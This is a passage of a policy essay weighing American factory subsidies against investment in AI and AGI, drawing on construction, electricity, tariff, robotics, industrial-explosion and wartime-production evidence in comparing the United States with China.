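Taking $72.5 billion from factories would mean giving up about 43% of a year's factory construction in the United States. A government that expected an intelligence explosion might still accept that for a three-week lead in AI. If research then went ten times faster and the lead lasted, those three weeks would equal about seven months of progress at the old pace. But ending chip subsidies alone would add at most ten days to the lead.

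Even these figures are probably too high. The companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so only part of any extra money would go into training. A country that wanted to stay three weeks ahead would also have to buy 10% more compute every year than it otherwise would, and this extra spending would rise with its budget. Google expects its servers to last six years, but if training compute grows fivefold a year, this year's extra 10% is only 2% of next year's total.

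Ideas matter as well as compute. By the formula, OpenAI's estimated elevenfold advantage in compute should have given it an 18-month lead over Moonshot, but Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 in less than six months. If the lead from spending $72.5 billion shrinks by the same proportion, it is about one week.

Money also can't always buy more compute. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Earlier in the year, Meta raised its forecast partly because it expected to pay more for components, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). If chipmakers are already producing all they can, another $72.5 billion mostly raises the price of the same chips.

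Under the same assumptions, connecting every new American data centre to the grid three weeks sooner would gain as much lead as spending another $72.5 billion. The case against factories is therefore stronger if they delay data centres than if they use up money, so it depends more on whether factories and data centres need the same inputs than on their budgets.

### Builders

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the annual rate of spending on factory construction fell by about $35 billion, while spending on data-centre construction rose by about $51 billion. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, thinks other projects are "being held back" (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Data centres may be taking workers and equipment from factories and other projects, but high prices and expensive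 loans would also hold projects back.

Spending on factory construction may also have fallen because the big plants are nearly finished. The consultancy FMI attributes the fall to chip and battery plants that have passed their most expensive stage of construction, according to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. construction spending forecast to decline about 1% in 2026* (2026). Anirban Basu of Associated Builders and Contractors gave a similar explanation in Construction Business Owner in October 2025, blaming the end of large CHIPS Act projects. Spending on plants for computers, electronics and electrical goods led the fall that December, dropping 5.5% in one month, according to the KPMG economist Yelena Maleyev (2026). A general shortage of builders would probably have reduced spending on food and plastics plants too, but that spending held up.

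The timing also fits this explanation. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Value of Construction Put in Place* (2026), factory construction fell by $35 billion in the year to January 2026, while all office construction, which includes data centres, rose by less than $4 billion. Factory building was therefore falling well before data-centre building surged. The Census Bureau later raised its office figure for September 2025 by about $15 billion, so the surge may have begun earlier than first reported, but it still came after factory building had started to decline.

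Construction workers as a whole should have time for more projects. Total construction spending fell by 2.7% in the year to September, and spending on home building alone fell by about $83 billion. KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026) reports that prices for construction inputs rose by 7.1% in the year to June, so Americans were building considerably less than a year earlier. But the workforce may also have shrunk, since Maleyev mentions that reduced immigration has slowed the growth of the labour force.

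A carpenter who has lost work on houses can't wire a data centre, because an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Data centres, chip plants and power stations all need unusually large numbers of electricians, and spending on power projects rose by 11% in the year to September. A new chip plant and a new data centre in the same county almost certainly bid for the same crews. A steel mill in another state competes with them much less, unless its electricians are willing to move.

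### Credit

Until recently, the big technology companies paid for data centres out of profits. In the first nine months of 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle doubled to $556.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). For the first time since 2011, their spending exceeded the cash that their businesses generated, which was $542.9 billion.

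Most of the extra money did not come from anyone who might have built a factory. Capital spending rose by about $280 billion. The companies brought in about $122 billion more from their own businesses than a year earlier and spent about $68 billion less on share buybacks. Those two sources cover about two thirds of the increase. For the rest, the companies saved less, drew on their reserves, borrowed or sold shares. Shareholders might have put some of the $68 billion into manufacturing, but they could equally have bought government bonds or houses.

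A factory owner would feel the competition when borrowing. The economist Aleksandar Tomic warned Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI companies' growing debts could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, though he had not measured an effect. If the interest rate on a $1 billion factory loan rose by half a percentage point, the owner would pay $5 million more a year, enough to stop a marginal project but not a very profitable one. This competition would hurt factories rather than AI, because an AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to lose a loan to a steel mill.

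### Electricity and the equipment to deliver it

Electricity shows the clearest signs of shortage. PJM runs the power market for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. In July 2024, the price it pays power stations to be available rose ninefold from one auction to the next, and the market's independent monitor attributed most of the extra cost to data centres. Everyone connected to the grid pays that price, so data centres in Virginia have helped raise the power bill of a car-parts factory in Ohio.

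Data centres can usually afford to pay more for power than heavy industry can. An aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, shut down in 2022 because electricity had become too expensive. In early 2026, the data-centre developer TeraWulf bought the site, which already had a large grid connection. The sale makes it very unlikely that anyone will reopen the smelter, though AI did not cause the closure.

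Closing factories would free less power than one might expect. If a car plant needs 50 megawatts and a large AI data centre needs 1,000, closing twenty car plants would free enough power for one data centre. Closing a factory in Texas also wouldn't ease a power shortage in Virginia. Smelters and chip plants use much more power than car plants. A government that wanted to save electricity for AI would therefore have a reason to discourage smelters, but it could hardly discourage chip plants, because AI needs the chips.

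Transformers and gas turbines are scarce everywhere. By 2025, buyers often waited more than two years for a large transformer, and companies ordering a large gas turbine could expect delivery around 2030. The transformer shortage began before the AI boom, when utilities were replacing old equipment and connecting wind and solar farms. A new steel mill adds to the wait for transformers, as does a housing estate or a wind farm, but a new transformer factory reduces it.

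### Immigrants and officials

Factories and AI companies both hire foreign engineers, but a shortage of them is largely the result of government policy. In September 2025, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which bring many software engineers to the United States. The same month, immigration officers detained about 475 people, most of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. The raid delayed the plant by at least two months.

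If the number of visas is fixed, giving one to an engineer who will set up a battery line may keep out an AI researcher. But a government can issue more visas at almost no cost, which would help both industries. In these two cases, the AI company and the battery plant had the same interest. Sumner's nostalgic nationalists may therefore do more damage to AI through the immigration rules they favour than through the factories they want to build, and those rules also make the factories harder to build.

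Factories and AI can also compete for officials' limited attention. The Commerce Department handles both. It awards the chip subsidies, investigates imports for new tariffs, licenses chip exports and tests Chinese AI models through CAISI. Still, cases in which factories distracted a government from AI are hard to find. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote in January 2025 that every conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China" and to AI. The same officials ran the largest programme of factory subsidies in decades.

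### Tariffs

Tariffs cost the government nothing, but they raise the price of materials for data centres, which use steel for their frames and a lot of copper for their wiring. In June 2025, the Trump administration doubled its tariffs on most imported steel and aluminium to 50%, and in August it put the same rate on many copper products.

The most expensive AI equipment has been largely exempt from US tariffs. In April 2025, the Trump administration exempted servers and other computers, chips and chipmaking machines from the broad "reciprocal" tariffs it had just announced. Those exemptions did not cover transformers, switchgear or cooling equipment. In January 2026, it put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for use in American data centres.

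Google's figures show roughly how much the exemptions matter. Suppose a company spends $1 billion, with $650 million on servers and networking equipment and $350 million on buildings. If a tenth of the money for buildings goes on metal goods, and the 50% tariff raises their price by the full amount, the project costs $17.5 million more, or 1.75%. A 25% tariff on servers and networking equipment, also passed on in full, would add another $162.5 million, or about 16%. By the formula for compute, the metal tariffs delay the United States by four days, and a tariff on servers would delay it by about five weeks.

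The share spent on metal is a guess, and this calculation leaves out delays. The servers in a $1 billion data centre can't run without a transformer that costs a few million dollars. If a tariff leads a foreign maker to send its transformers to other countries first, the data centre may stand idle.

The tariffs also hurt the factories that the government wants. A new car plant needs steel beams, copper cable and imported machine tools, which lack the broad exemption that servers have. So the metal tariffs probably raise its costs by a larger percentage than a data centre's. Steel mills benefit from the tariffs, but most factories buy steel rather than make it.

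### How each country divides its effort

The United States has put most of its new investment into AI without any official deciding that it should. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls the American economy "a highly leveraged bet on deep learning". Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, trains large networks on data. By "leveraged", Ball means that much depends on the bet and that some of the money is borrowed. He attributes the bet mostly to AI companies, cloud companies and banks, and less to the administration's policies.

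His title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that methods using more compute eventually beat methods based on human expertise. Ball thinks leading American companies have organised themselves around this belief and that China has not. He describes China as concentrating on robots and other machines with AI in them, on following American models closely and cheaply, and on putting AI to work now, particularly in factories. He thinks each country has chosen what it is already good at. A commenter under the essay objects that Beijing never chose open models as a strategy. According to the commenter, DeepSeek released its models on its own initiative, other companies copied it, and officials were as surprised as anyone by its success.

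Ball expects the American bet on AI to pay off. Even so, he advises the government to put robotics near the top of its list of uses for the foreign investment it obtains through trade deals, and data centres, "which are already amply funded", near the bottom.

China's spending is hard to compare with America's because its government does not publish totals for factory subsidies or AI investment, and much of its support takes the form of cheap loans and land. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that China's industrial policy costs about 4% of national income a year, which was roughly $700 billion in 2023. That is close to what the four American companies are spending in 2026, though the Chinese figure covers every favoured industry, including chips. In 2024, China set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, which is more than the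 CHIPS Act's direct funding.

China's technology companies spend far less than America's. In February 2025, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon expects to spend four times that in 2026 alone. But China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, about 8,950 terawatt-hours compared with 4,439, according to SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. A Chinese data centre is therefore less likely than an American one to take power that a factory needs, and more likely to be short of chips.

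The idea of one national budget fits China better than the United States, because Chinese officials can tell state banks and local governments where to invest. They have mostly chosen industry. Transformer points out that China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. If AGI should come first, China's government is making the mistake of favoring industry on a much larger scale than the US government.

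### Who gains from talk of a race

American companies have often cited the race with China when asking the government for things that would help their business. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later decided that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including one to let companies train AI on copyrighted work.

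It is harder to show that the argument worked. California's governor vetoed the safety bill, but his main stated reason was that it judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Palantir and Scale AI both warned about China and both won large Pentagon contracts, but the Pentagon might have wanted their products anyway. Transformer also has ties to disclose, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for work at RAND and at another research centre that Transformer describes as influential in spreading the idea of a race.

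Defenders of the companies answer that the danger is real and that regulation would slow American firms while Chinese firms kept going. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 showed how close the race was. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The formula for compute gives the defenders some support, since a rule that delayed every American model by three weeks would shorten the lead as much as losing 10% of the compute. But they would have to show that a particular rule causes such a delay, not just point to competition with China.

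The companies' interests also differ. Anthropic cites the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, cites it to argue against them. They can't both be right, so a government can't simply adopt whatever policy companies say the race requires.

The requests that Transformer describes are mostly for lighter rules, government contracts and faster construction of data centres, and none is for cutting factory subsidies. SCSP, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went further in its memorandum of early 2025, asking for several government AGI projects modelled on the Manhattan Project and a national bank that would lend at low rates to large AGI infrastructure. If Congress created such a bank, public money for AI would become large enough to compete with public money for factories, and officials would have to choose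 between lending for a data centre and lending for a steel mill.

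## What factories contribute to building AI and to national power

Most of the cost of a data centre is manufactured equipment, so a government that lent only for data centres would still depend on factories. How much a country's factories add to AI therefore depends on what they make and whether the country could buy it elsewhere.

### What a data centre contains

| Part | What it does | Main places of manufacture |
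|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Carry out the calculations | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | Holds the model's weights where the logic chip can read them quickly | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Advanced packaging | Joins logic chips and memory into one unit | Mostly Taiwan |
| Transformers | Change the voltage of the electricity | China, South Korea, Mexico, Europe, United States |
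| Large gas turbines | Generate the electricity | United States, Germany, Japan |
| Cooling equipment | Removes heat | Many countries |

Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Even the chips that TSMC makes in Arizona have been going to Taiwan for packaging. Production of some more basic parts of the AI supply chain is just as concentrated. The core of a large electrical transformer needs a special steel that loses little energy as the current alternates, and Cleveland-Cliffs, which rolls it in Pennsylvania and Ohio, has long been the only American producer.

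Memory is now the tightest limit on building AI, according to Chuang's *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is* (2026). Prices support this. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* cites an estimate that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have about 90% of that market, and they have moved production towards the kinds of memory that AI servers use. SK Hynix has warned that high-bandwidth memory could be in short supply until 2030. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) also reports a growing shortage of chip packaging.

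Other observers think the problem has moved from chips to buildings and power. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports from an October industry forum that power, slow construction, immature technologies and funding could hold back American data centres. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half their planned capacity in the near term. State regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for an Oracle project, and the company issued a legal notice to protect itself against delay or cancellation.

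Both accounts can be right, because the scarcest input differs from place to place. If a company has chips for ten data centres but electricity for only five, another transformer factory might help it this year, but another chip factory won't. If it has the electricity but can't get memory, a memory-chip factory might help and a transformer factory won't.

A new chip factory also takes years to start producing chips. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. A similar plant begun now would open in 2030, after Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder but well before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI. The plant could still matter if AGI came first, because the AGI's owner would want to run more copies of it. In Sytsma's model, a leader short of hardware can keep its advantage only by spending its income on more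 hardware.

Chip factories can be bad investments too. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won in 2023, when memory chips were plentiful. Sam Altman has warned that several chipmakers may be planning for the same orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. But customers had already contracted for more than 75% of Micron's supply for its 2027 financial year, so a government that funds chip factories might mostly be paying for plants that private buyers would finance anyway.

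### Whether the factories have to be at home

No country makes everything that AI needs. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*

One analysis divides the technology behind AI into eight layers and compares China with a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The democracies dominate chips, cloud computing and applications, and have a slight edge in communications networks. China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The two sides are level in AI models.

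A supporter of putting AGI first can use this to argue that America needs the factories but can rely on those in other countries. Buying memory from South Korea frees American workers for other work, and Goujon and colleagues themselves think that only a coalition can match China's scale. This argument is sound for most goods in peacetime. It is weakest for Taiwan, because a war over the island could stop the supply of advanced chips just when the United States most needed them. It also doesn't apply to magnets and batteries, because China is the dominant supplier.

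### What AGI would need in order to act

An AGI in a data centre could write software, break into computers and give people advice. To make a vaccine or a ship, it would need people willing to follow its instructions or machines it could control. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says this lack of bodies and infrastructure is the main bottleneck after AGI, though he expects a rapid economic transformation to overcome it.

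Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call such a transformation an "industrial explosion" and divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, the stock of machines would double about once a year. In the third, tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks.

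The tenfold estimate for the first stage is hard to accept. A welder with perfect instructions makes fewer mistakes and wastes less time, but he can't weld ten times as fast, and if he could, the plant would need far more metal and electricity. Much of the gain would have to come from new machines made by other factories.

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines the second stage in more detail, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If robots could do all the work, the economy could put most of its output into more machines, power stations and robots. Binder calculates that physical output could then double roughly every year, without any new technology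 beyond the AI and robots. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

He argues that an AI that can do every remote job could also control robots, since it could operate them remotely. People have handled radioactive material with remotely operated machines since the 1940s. He also expects robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, which is six weeks of continuous work or 25 weeks in a plant that runs 40 hours a week. This leaves out electricity and repairs, but the robot would still be a bargain if it worked as well as a person.

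The economy's first doubling would be much slower than the later ones, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models this growth using energy output as a rough measure of the whole economy. With existing plants working their normal hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, 6.2 years to quadruple and 7.7 years to grow eightfold. Running everything around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays and savings lengthen it again to four or five years.

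All of these figures start from the day machines can do every job in production. If people remain necessary for one task in 20, Binder thinks production could still grow twentyfold, because workers freed from the other tasks could do that one. This assumes they can retrain quickly.

### Whether a larger industrial base could overtake the first AGI

Binder writes that a two-year head start would bring four times the production. This follows if output doubles every year and both countries start with equal industries, but China already generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. A country that starts with twice as much industry is one doubling ahead, a lead of one year if output doubles annually but only one month if it doubles monthly.

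The table compares a country that gets AGI first with a rival that has twice its industry but gets AGI six months later. It assumes that each country's output starts doubling when it gets AGI, and that both then grow at the same pace.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output compared with the follower's, once both are growing |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.71 times |
| 8 months | 0.84 times |
| 6 months | Equal |
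| 4 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 32 times |

Davidson, Hadshar and Binder estimate a doubling time of one year for early robot factories. At that pace, the country behind in AGI would keep its industrial lead. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates that production methods designed for robots could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. Either country could then be ahead. If doubling took only weeks, the first country to build AGI would win easily. An industrial base therefore matters most when physical growth is fast by today's standards but not extremely fast.

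The leader might also grow faster because its AI is better. If its output doubled every eight months and the follower's every twelve, the leader would draw level a year after it reached AGI and then pull ahead. But if the first few years are as slow as the transition model suggests, a six-month lead would help less than the table shows. China would need enough chips to run its robots, and American export controls could keep it short of them.

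In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. Such a state could hold down consumption and overrule local objections to power stations. The arithmetic makes this credible, but only if the state gets its own AGI before the leader can stop it.

### Robots

China has a much larger lead in installing robots than in generating electricity, as the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* shows.

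| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 354,000 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 |
| Japan | 36,219 |
| South Korea | 30,000 |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots, about nine times as many as the United States, partly because it has far more factory workers. China has only 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, fewer than the United States, Germany (449) or South Korea (1,220), according to the federation's figures on the trade site I-Connect007. China's factories still have a great deal of manual work to automate.

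Most of these machines are also fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement, so their number is weak evidence of who could build robots for an AGI. The supply of parts is better evidence. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that China makes better batteries and actuators (the motors and joints that move a robot), and that Chinese robots may be stronger and more durable, though American ones may be smarter. Chinese brands supplied 55% of the robots China installed in 2025, slightly less than the year before, because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster.

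America is behind because it has fewer factories to put robots in and fewer firms that make the parts, not because it lacks money. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the worldwide market for industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, about what the four big American technology companies spend in eight days. The United States could afford many more robots, but Ball expects rebuilding its manufacturing base to take many years.

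### Chinese overcapacity

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China gains an advantage in AI from having more factories than the market needs, which economists usually consider a weakness. The surplus exists because local officials have won promotion by meeting targets for investment and output, state banks have kept lending, and each province has backed its own favored companies. Manufacturers cut prices to survive, so people buy more of the cars, drones and robots that can carry AI.

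Her main example is electric cars. More than 60% of those sold in China have driver-assistance features, and each car can collect data on what its sensors detect and how its driver reacts. At least 45 localities have announced industrial parks for drones, and the drone manufacturer DJI has cut some prices by more than 20%. DJI says its agricultural drones now spray about a third of China's farmland.

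Zhang is convincing about hardware but less so about AI. China has more cars on the road, yet Ball writes that by most accounts American self-driving cars drive better, which suggests that having more cars isn't enough to produce the best self-driving software. A small fleet designed to drive itself may produce more useful data than millions of cars driven by people. Cheap hardware would become a greater advantage once a good enough AI existed to control it.

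Overcapacity also has drawbacks, which Zhang says include duplicated investment, thin margins and trade disputes. The IMF economists who calculated the cost of China's industrial policy also estimated that the policy lowers the country's productivity by about 1.2%. In TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*, Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno warn that if many countries automate their factories at once, the result could be a glut of goods, dumping and political unrest over lost jobs. Goujon and colleagues add that China depends on foreign buyers, and that much of its capacity could stand idle if rich democracies excluded its connected devices.

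A government that copied this policy would therefore be buying expensive insurance. Spare capacity to make batteries and motors might be worth it, because a country could use them in robots and weapons. Spare capacity to make dishwashers is harder to defend unless dishwasher factories share suppliers with these other industries, as in the view that Collison records.

### Production in a long war

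The Second World War shows that a larger industry can defeat better technology. In 1944, the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft, Germany about 40,000 and Japan about 28,000. Germany had the first jet fighter to enter combat, the Me 262, but built only about 1,400 and lacked the fuel, trained pilots and durable engines to fly most of them. It also had the first ballistic missile, but neither weapon changed the result, because only the Allies could replace their losses.

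Even the atomic bomb depended on industry, though it might seem to show that a few scientists' ideas can matter more than any number of aircraft. More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium. America could afford this in the middle of a war because it already had the largest industry in the world.

The war in Ukraine has used up ammunition faster than rich countries could make it. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was producing about 250,000 artillery shells a month. Before the invasion, the United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025, but was making only about 40,000 that summer. The American economy was more than ten times the size of Russia's, but wealth alone did not produce shells quickly. Russia had kept old plants and stocks that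 the West had given up.

Ukraine partly made up for its shortage of shells with drones, and its government reported that the country made more than two million in 2024. This is good evidence that technology matters as well as factories, because a cheap new weapon partly replaced an older one. But Ukraine needed enormous numbers of drones and bought many of their motors, batteries and electronics from China. The journalist Patrick McGee quotes a Carnegie Endowment warning that dominance in robotics would greatly strengthen China in autonomous warfare.

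American stocks of advanced weapons are small. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that in its war games over Taiwan, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. During twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces fired roughly a quarter of their stock of one important missile interceptor, according to press reports. Its factory was making about a dozen a year.

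Ships would be even harder to replace. China built more than half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage in 2024, and the United States built about 0.1%. A yard that builds container ships can't immediately build destroyers, and the American navy is still stronger in submarines and aircraft carriers. But in a war lasting years, China could repair and replace ships much faster than the United States could.

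Industrial capacity decides how long a country can keep fighting after its first plan fails, and it may deter an enemy who expects a long war. But if a country loses a war in two weeks, its shipyards don't matter.

### Whether AI could replace the missing factories

A supporter of putting AGI first can reply that a superior AI would make the old arsenals obsolete. Better guidance software might let drones find their targets despite jamming, so a thousand old drones could do the work of ten thousand. A country with this software would need fewer factories, but a rival with more drones would gain more from it if it could copy or steal it. An AI that disabled the enemy's weapons by hacking would need hardly any factories, but Weisiger points out that it would still have to get into systems cut off from outside networks.

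The other reply is that AI could rebuild industry quickly when the country needed it. Past projects give some idea of the time involved.

| Plant | Construction began | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, Michigan | April 1941 | September 1942 | 17 months |
| Tesla's car plant, Shanghai | January 2019 | December 2019 | 11 months |
| TSMC's first chip plant, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About three and a half years |

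A factory takes time to reach full output after it starts producing. Ford had the country's most experienced mass-production engineers and a government that gave the work priority, but it did not reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944, about three years after it started building. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, most factories take one to two years to build, and the best large projects take about six months.

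AI could speed up design, paperwork and worker training, and robots could build at night. But even if each factory took six months to build, a country that waited for AGI before making missiles would get almost none from its new plants in the first half-year. If it also lacked machine tools, it would have to make those first. These delays matter most just after AGI, when the leader's advantage in AI is supposed to be greatest and a frightened rival has the strongest reason to attack. They would matter much less five or ten years later.

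How much industry a country needs in advance also depends on the length of this gap. The country needs enough weapons to survive the first few years, and enough machine tools, electrical equipment and skilled people to expand quickly, but not every factory it might one day use.

### Which factories complement AI

This ranking orders factories by how much their output helps a country build or use AI. A high rank does not necessarily mean that a factory deserves more public money, since buyers may already be paying for it.

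| Rank | Kind of factory | Value to AI | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logic chips, memory and packaging | Without them there is no AI to run | High, but with a risk of overbuilding |
| 2 | Transformers, turbines and other power equipment | Let data centres and robot factories operate | High, because the grid needs them anyway |
| 3 | Robots, motors, batteries, magnets and machine tools | Let AI do physical work and build more factories | Fairly high, in cars, drones and ordinary automation |
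| 4 | Drones, missiles, shells and warships | Protect the country and give military AI something to control | High if there is a war |
| 5 | Car plants | Keep suppliers and skills that robots and weapons might need | Moderate |
| 6 | Ordinary steel, appliances and furniture | Usually very little | Depends on whether they can compete |

Power equipment could reasonably come first in the table. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy production limits an automated economy's growth more than anything else does. Power equipment is also the safest choice for a government unsure about AGI, because houses and ordinary factories need transformers too. Chips come first only because AI cannot run without them, however much electricity a country has.

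Car plants are the hardest to classify. American car companies made engines, tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and a modern electric car shares many parts with a robot. A plant that buys its motors and batteries from local suppliers supports the third group, while one that assembles imported parts mostly supports its own workforce.

Plants that a government supports mainly for their jobs fare worst, partly because modern plants provide so few. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker found that American steelmakers shipped about as much in 2005 as in the early 1960s, with about 400,000 fewer workers, a drop of about 75%. In Donawitz, Austria, a rolling mill that opened in the last decade needed about 14 people to make half a million tonnes of steel wire a year. That count excludes maintenance, management and the blast furnaces next door, but the older mill had employed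 hundreds.

New plants in rich countries will probably use even more machines. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories moving to high-wage countries to increase demand for automation, although it represents the industry that would sell it. DW's *Germany's industrial titans embrace the AI age* (2025) reports that modernising German factories puts thousands of jobs at risk. Firms that adopt robots often grow and hire more people, but Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that American areas with more robots lost jobs overall between 1990 and 2007.

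Protecting such jobs is also expensive. After the United States put tariffs on washing machines in 2018, manufacturers created about 1,800 American jobs, and the economists Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot estimated that each job cost consumers about $815,000 a year. The government could have helped those workers for less money, whether or not it cared about AGI.

AGI might briefly improve the case for factory jobs. Binder expects investors would rush to build robots and automated plants, and that more people might work in factories until the machines could replace them. Those jobs would be in machine tools, construction and electrical equipment, so subsidizing an ordinary steel mill would be a poor way to prepare for them. Cleveland-Cliffs' mill in Butler, Pennsylvania, is a better model. It employs more than a thousand people in an old steel town to make steel for the transformers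 that data centres are waiting for.
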